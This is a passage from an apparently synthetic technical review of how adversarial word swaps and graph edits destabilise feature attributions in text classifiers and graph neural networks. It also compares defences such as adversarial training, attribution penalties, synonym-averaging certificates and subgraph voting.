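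But the image attack follows gradients and the text attack doesn't, so part of the gap may reflect the strength of the search. The attribution method also differs slightly, because integrated gradients is run from different starting points. *FAR* uses a black image, Ghorbani and colleagues use a mean image for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and Ivankay and colleagues use an all-zero embedding for text. Sarpong and Commey give a blurred image and a paraphrased sentence as examples of starting points suited to different kinds of data. Nobody has shown that any of these are equivalent.

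The random controls aren't comparable across domains either. Random changes caused more than 70% of the loss of overlap on ImageNet, 57% of the drop for DistilBERT on SST-2 at the smallest budget, and 37% of the change in GSAT's explanations on MUTAG. The image control uses the full budget on every pixel, whereas the text control draws from a list of filtered synonyms and the graph control mostly adds edges. The lower share for graphs could therefore mean that the attack is better or that the control is weaker.

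Settling the question would require applying the same protocol in several domains, with matched budgets, measures and controls. No such study has turned up. Ivánkay's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text*, comes closest because it covers both text and images. He attacked text classifiers on five data sets, then developed a training method and tested it on three biomedical text data sets and on image classifiers. In the thesis's summary, he compares training methods within a domain but does not compare the fragility of text attributions with that of image attributions.

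### Does the curvature explanation carry over?

Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that converting inputs to discrete values may protect against attacks on explanations, because they attribute fragility to high dimensionality and non-linearity. By this reasoning, text should be safer than images. But a text model's input can be high-dimensional even when an attacker has few changes to choose from. BERT receives 768 numbers for each token, so a 20-token sentence becomes 15,360 numbers, while the attacker has only a few hundred possible single swaps.

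For gradient methods, part of the explanation does carry over. If $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of a sentence before and after a swap and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, then for any smooth network

$$\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1 H\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)(x'-x)\,dt .$$

The gradient can therefore change only if the score curves somewhere on the line between the two sentences, but high curvature there doesn't guarantee a change. Suppose the slope along the line is $1+\sin(2\pi t)$, where $t=0$ is the old word and $t=1$ is the new one. The slope reaches 2 at $t=0.25$ and 0 at $t=0.75$, but it's 1 at both words. An image attacker could stop at the worst point, whereas a text attacker can only use points that correspond to words.

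Curvature at the original sentence may also be a poor guide to attributions after a word swap. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) bounds the change in the gradient by the step size times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$ at the original input. The proof uses an approximation that is accurate only for short steps, but a word swap replaces a token's whole embedding at once. Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem also requires both inputs to have the same score, and word swaps rarely preserve the score exactly.

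For text, integrated gradients averages gradients at points between the all-zero embedding and the sentence's embedding, and almost none of those points match real words. Curvature in these regions can affect the scores even though no attacker can place a sentence there.

Curvature can't explain the jumps in the decision-tree example, because the tree's output is flat between thresholds and its second derivatives there are zero.

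When a method scores a feature by removing it, the robustness of its attributions depends more on how steeply the model's output changes than on how sharply it curves. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives limits on how much such attributions can change when the input changes, and finds that the attributions are more robust when the model's output changes less steeply.

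Leave-one-out scores a word by how much the model's output changes when that word is deleted. If the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then moving from one text to another changes both the output for the full text and the output without the word by at most $L$ times the distance between the two texts. The score therefore changes by at most $2L$ times that distance, whether the text changes gradually or in a single jump. When one word is swapped for another, the swapped word's own score changes by exactly as much as the output does, because deleting either word leaves the same text. A swap that keeps the output constant can therefore change only the scores of the other words.

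## Can models and explanation methods be made to resist these changes?

The easiest defence would be ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to keep its predictions on attacked texts. A model with steadier predictions might also have steadier attributions. Sinha and colleagues attacked every SST-2 training sentence with TextFooler, trained a BERT classifier on the results, and then ran ExplainFooler on it. They did the same for AG News with 10,000 attacked training texts. The table gives the rank correlations for integrated gradients when fewer than 10% of the words change.

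| Model | SST-2: attack | SST-2: random swaps | AG News: attack | AG News: random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| BERT, trained on attacks | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The BERT model was trained to keep its predictions, but its attributions are the least stable in every column, so this kind of training doesn't guarantee stable attributions. We can't conclude that the training made them less stable, because Sinha and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary BERT. The three models also differ in size and pretraining, and the other two came ready-made from a public library. The nearest figure for an ordinary BERT is the 0.71 that Yang and colleagues found after one swap on SST-2, but they used a different attack and different synonyms.

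The training could plausibly hurt, because a classifier that still predicts "negative" after an attacker has replaced "tedious" must rely more on the other words, so its attributions should shift towards them.

### Training against changed attributions

A more direct defence is to penalise attribution changes during training. Ivankay and colleagues designed such a method for images, called FAR, and adapted it to text in *DARE*. For each training text $s$, the program searches for the altered text $\tilde s$ that does the most damage, then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that damage:

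$$\tilde s=\arg\max_{s'\in N(s)}\big[(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\,D\big(A(s'),A(s)\big)\big],$$

$$\min_\theta\sum_s\big[(1-\delta)\,\ell(\tilde s)+\delta\,D\big(A(\tilde s),A(s)\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss and $D$ is the distance between two attributions. The settings $\gamma$ and $\delta$ control how much the attribution counts in each step. When both are 0, this is ordinary adversarial training.

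For text, a greedy word search called DARE replaces the gradient search used on images. It ranks words by the gradient of the attribution distance, which is faster than blanking out each word in turn, and takes replacements from a language model suited to the field. For cancer research abstracts, that model was PubMedBERT, whose top five predictions included the hidden word 91% of the time, compared with 73% for DistilBERT. During training, the search can drop the rule that the predicted class must stay the same, so one altered text can test both the prediction and the attribution.

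They tested the method on two data sets, one of 1,852 cancer abstracts labelled with the traits of cancer they discuss and one of 215,063 patient reviews of drugs. The attack could change up to 5% of the words. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the old and new attributions.

| Data set | Attribution method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
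| Cancer abstracts | Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cancer abstracts | DeepLIFT | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Cancer abstracts | Gradient saliency | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cancer abstracts | Attention | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews | DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Drug reviews | Gradient saliency | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
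| Drug reviews | Attention | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The three models for each data set share an architecture, so comparing them isolates the effect of training. Adversarial training helped in every row, though often only slightly. The paper cites ExplainFooler as earlier evidence that adversarial training makes text attributions more robust, but ExplainFooler's tables don't show this. The attribution penalty helped more. The penalty used only integrated gradients, but the other three methods also became more stable, so the training probably changed how the model responds to word swaps, not just the output of one method.

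On a third data set, hospital discharge summaries averaging 2,500 words, changing at most 0.5% of the words lowered the similarity for integrated gradients to 0.0, with or without adversarial training. The researchers report no model trained with the attribution penalty on these texts, probably because it would have needed too much memory. The penalty requires storing several forward and backward passes, and even on the much shorter cancer abstracts they had to cut the batch size from 128 to 4.

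Improving stability reduced the F1 score on the cancer abstracts from 0.82 to 0.78 with adversarial training and to 0.73 with the penalty. On the drug reviews, accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.92 with both methods.

The final test attacked the defended models directly, with full access to them. But the training penalty had used the same search, source of replacements and budget. A different search might do more damage, and the researchers warn that a stronger attack could succeed. They report no random control.

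They did not test whether the explanations became more or less faithful, and one of their examples raises some concern. In a patient's review of a diabetes drug, the attack on the model trained with the penalty changed "blood sugar control" to "blood pressure control" and "essential oil" to "olive oil". The attributions for the original and altered reviews had a similarity of 0.58, compared with −0.07 for the ordinary model under its own attack. If the training examples contain swaps like these, the penalty trains the model to give the same attributions to texts that mean different things.

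In his thesis, Ivánkay presents the training method as a general framework that includes earlier robust-training objectives. He reports that it performs about as well as existing methods on images, or better.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

For methods that score a feature by removing it, the limits derived by Lin and colleagues suggest that training the model so its output changes less steeply is another defence. Their experiments on synthetic and real data confirm that this makes the attributions more robust. The limits also cover small changes to the model itself, and because they are proven, they hold even against an attacker who knows everything about the model. With this defence, a removal score is still an exact measure of what removal does, but the model may lose accuracy if it can't respond sharply to a decisive feature.

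However, limiting how far scores can move does not limit how far their ranks can move. Halving a classifier's output, for example, halves its steepness and therefore the limit, but it also halves every leave-one-out score, so the ranking is as easy to disturb as before. Smoothing stabilises the ranking only if it shrinks the changes in the scores proportionally more than the scores themselves.

### Guarantees from averaging over synonyms

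A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter a result. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) obtains one for text classifiers by averaging over random synonym swaps. It makes many copies of a text, replacing each word at random with one from a set of up to 100 related words, including the word itself. The class that the classifier predicts most often across these copies becomes the new prediction.

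Suppose an attacker replaces a word with a synonym. The synonym has its own set of related words, and if the two sets overlap almost completely, the random copies will look almost the same as before. Let $o_i$ be the smallest overlap, as a share of the set, between word $i$'s set and that of any of its synonyms. If the attacker changes the words with the smallest overlaps, the share of copies assigned to any class can move by at most

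$$q=1-\prod_i o_i .$$

The prediction is safe if the leading class is ahead of the next by more than $2q$. For example, with overlaps of 0.95, three swaps give $q=0.14$ and require a margin of 0.29, while ten swaps give $q=0.40$ and require a margin of 0.80. When a group of connected synonyms has at most 100 words, all its members share one set, so swapping them has no effect.

On IMDB, TextFooler cut the accuracy of an ordinary BERT from 91% to 20.1%. With averaging, BERT's predictions were provably correct for 87.35% of the reviews, even if the attacker could replace every word. Results varied with the size of the sets. For a small convolutional network, sets of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered texts and 65.6% certified accuracy, sets of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and sets of 1,000 gave less than 68% on both. The guarantee covers only attackers who keep to the synonym table, including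 those who know the method.

The guarantee also covers only the predicted class, so the attribution could still change completely. But the proof limits how much any average over the random copies can change, so the same argument would apply to an attribution averaged over them. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no permitted set of swaps could move an averaged score by more than $q$, and two words whose averaged scores differ by more than $2q$ would keep their order.

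That would protect only large gaps between scores. In the headache description that Burger and colleagues explained with LIME, "headaches" scored 2.80 and the next word 0.30, or 1 and 0.11 when scaled so that the top score is 1. With $q=0.14$, a certificate would guarantee that "headaches" stays first, but not the order of the words below it. The averaged scores would also be less faithful, because they would describe groups of up to 100 related words at each position instead of the words in the text.

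### Guarantees from voting over subgraphs

The five researchers who built the loss-based and deduction-based attacks on GNN explainers later proposed a defence, XGNNCert, in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*. It works for any explainer that gives edges importance scores, and has four steps:

1. A hash function, which turns any text into a fixed number, assigns each pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups (70 by default).
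2. The program builds one subgraph per group. It contains the graph's real edges from that group, plus every possible edge from a random 30% of the other groups, whether or not those edges exist in the graph.
3. The GNN classifies each subgraph, and the majority decides the class.
4. The explainer scores the edges in each subgraph that agrees with the majority. An edge gets a vote each time it is among the top 30%, and the $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

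The added edges do not depend on the input graph, so flipping one edge changes only one subgraph. An attacker who flips $M$ edges can therefore take at most $M$ votes from one edge and give at most $M$ to another, which closes a gap of up to $2M$.

Suppose the five edges of an explanation have 40, 36, 30, 25 and 22 votes, and the strongest other edges have 21, 18, 15 and 12. To leave only one original edge in the explanation, the attacker must replace the other four. The weakest replacement has 12 votes and would have to catch up with the original edge that has 36.

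| Original edges certain to remain | Fewest votes among them | Votes of the edge that must catch up | Flips tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 22 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 25 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| 2 of 5 | 36 | 12 | 11 |

The guarantee is therefore strong for part of an explanation but may not hold for all of it. In the best-known result, on synthetic graphs with planted house patterns, at least two explanatory edges survive an average of 6.2 arbitrary flips. The paper gives the size of the full explanation as five edges in one place and six in another.

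The researchers also ran their earlier attack on the defended explainer with a budget of two flips. The table shows these results and the downside of the defence for PGExplainer applied to a GCN classifier, with 70 subgraphs. Explanation accuracy is the share of returned edges that belong to the known correct explanation.

| Data set | Explanation accuracy: original | With voting | Prediction accuracy: original | With voting | Explanatory edges changed by attack |
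|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House patterns | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 7.4% |
| Diamond patterns | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0% |
| Wheel patterns | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 4.2% |
| Molecules with benzene rings | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.758 | 0.723 | 1.4% |
| Molecules with fluoride and carbonyl groups | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.692 | 1.4% |

An earlier defence without a guarantee, V-InfoR, lost between 48% and 84% of its explanatory edges to the same attack. The researchers say that voting maintains explanation accuracy, which is roughly true for the houses and diamonds, but accuracy fell by 30% on the last set of molecules. Accuracy there is higher with other values of $T$ (0.452 with 50 subgraphs), but fewer subgraphs generally mean a weaker guarantee.

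The attack in this test was not designed for a voting scheme, but this matters less than it did for DARE because the certificate holds against any attack within the stated number of flips.

A more serious concern is that the votes depend on so little of each graph. The house graphs have 15.6 edges on average, and each real edge belongs to only one group, so on average at least 54 of the 70 subgraphs contain only the added edges, which are the same whatever the graph's real edges are. In these subgraphs, the GNN can learn about the particular graph only from its nodes and their features. Much of the guaranteed stability may therefore come from votes that the graph's real edges never influenced. The high accuracy on planted patterns shows that the explanations are still informative, but not that they reflect how the original GNN uses the edges. Also, 6.2 flips are 40% of an average house graph's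 edges, and a faithful explanation might well change after that many flips.

XGNNCert takes $T$ times as long as the explainer it uses, though the runs can happen in parallel. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, which isn't a problem for graphs that average 10 to 21 nodes. The published version handles only predictions for whole graphs, not for single nodes such as those in the Amazon network.

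The researchers left out GNNExplainer because it was too unstable even without an attack. Across five runs on the same graphs, 37% to 77% of its explanatory edges differed between runs. They had measured only 2% to 18% on other data sets in their 2024 attack paper, so noise may account for more of GNNExplainer's measured fragility on some graphs than those figures suggested.

### Explainers built to be stable

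GNNExplainer fits a new mask to every graph, so it can easily fit details that matter only for that graph. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) instead base explanations on what many graphs have in common. Their method, RCExplainer, works on GNNs whose final layers divide the space of graph representations into regions with flat boundaries. For each class, it looks for regions that contain many training graphs of that class and few or none of any other.

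It then trains a small network to pick explanatory edges under two requirements. These edges alone should keep the graph in its region, and removing them should push the graph across at least one boundary.

To test stability, Bajaj and colleagues added random noise to node features and randomly added or deleted edges, keeping only altered graphs whose predicted class did not change. They measured how well the new edge scores recovered the original top eight edges. RCExplainer did best on all three data sets, although PGExplainer came close on the mutagenicity molecules, which share many structures such as carbon rings.

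They also measured fidelity, the drop in the GNN's confidence after removing the explanation. RCExplainer had the highest fidelity at every explanation size. In these experiments, a version of RCExplainer without the shared boundaries had both lower stability and lower fidelity. However, RCExplainer trains its network to choose edges whose removal changes the prediction, and the fidelity test measures nearly the same thing. As Ju and colleagues showed for text, removal tests favour methods that work in a similar way to the test.

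These experiments did not include an attacker. The XGNNCert paper states that RCExplainer also fails against the stronger attacks, but its results table includes only V-InfoR.

### Buying stability at the expense of faithfulness

An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but useless, and an attribution method can become more stable by moving partway towards one. In the four-word example from the first section, a swap changed the scores from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (3, 4, 1, 2), with a Spearman correlation of 0.6. If we average each list with the fixed scores (9, 6, 3, 0), which favour early words whatever they are, the lists become (6.5, 4.5, 2.5, 0.5) and (6, 5, 2, 1), and the correlation rises to 1. The new scores are more stable only because they include fixed scores that don't depend on the text.

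Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, and cites the study by Yin and colleagues, whose results support this only in part. Gradient times input did badly on both stability and the removal test, but the most stable method didn't do best on the removal test.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a related result for models trained with penalties on their explanations. One penalty made the models more robust when a misleading shortcut in the data changed, but it lowered the fidelity of their explanations. Robustness here refers to the predictions, as with Sinha and colleagues' BERT, not to the attributions. The study concludes that researchers need to test fidelity separately because they can't infer it from robustness.

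The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the usual tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A defence that doesn't lower faithfulness scores on a removal test may therefore still lower them on another test.
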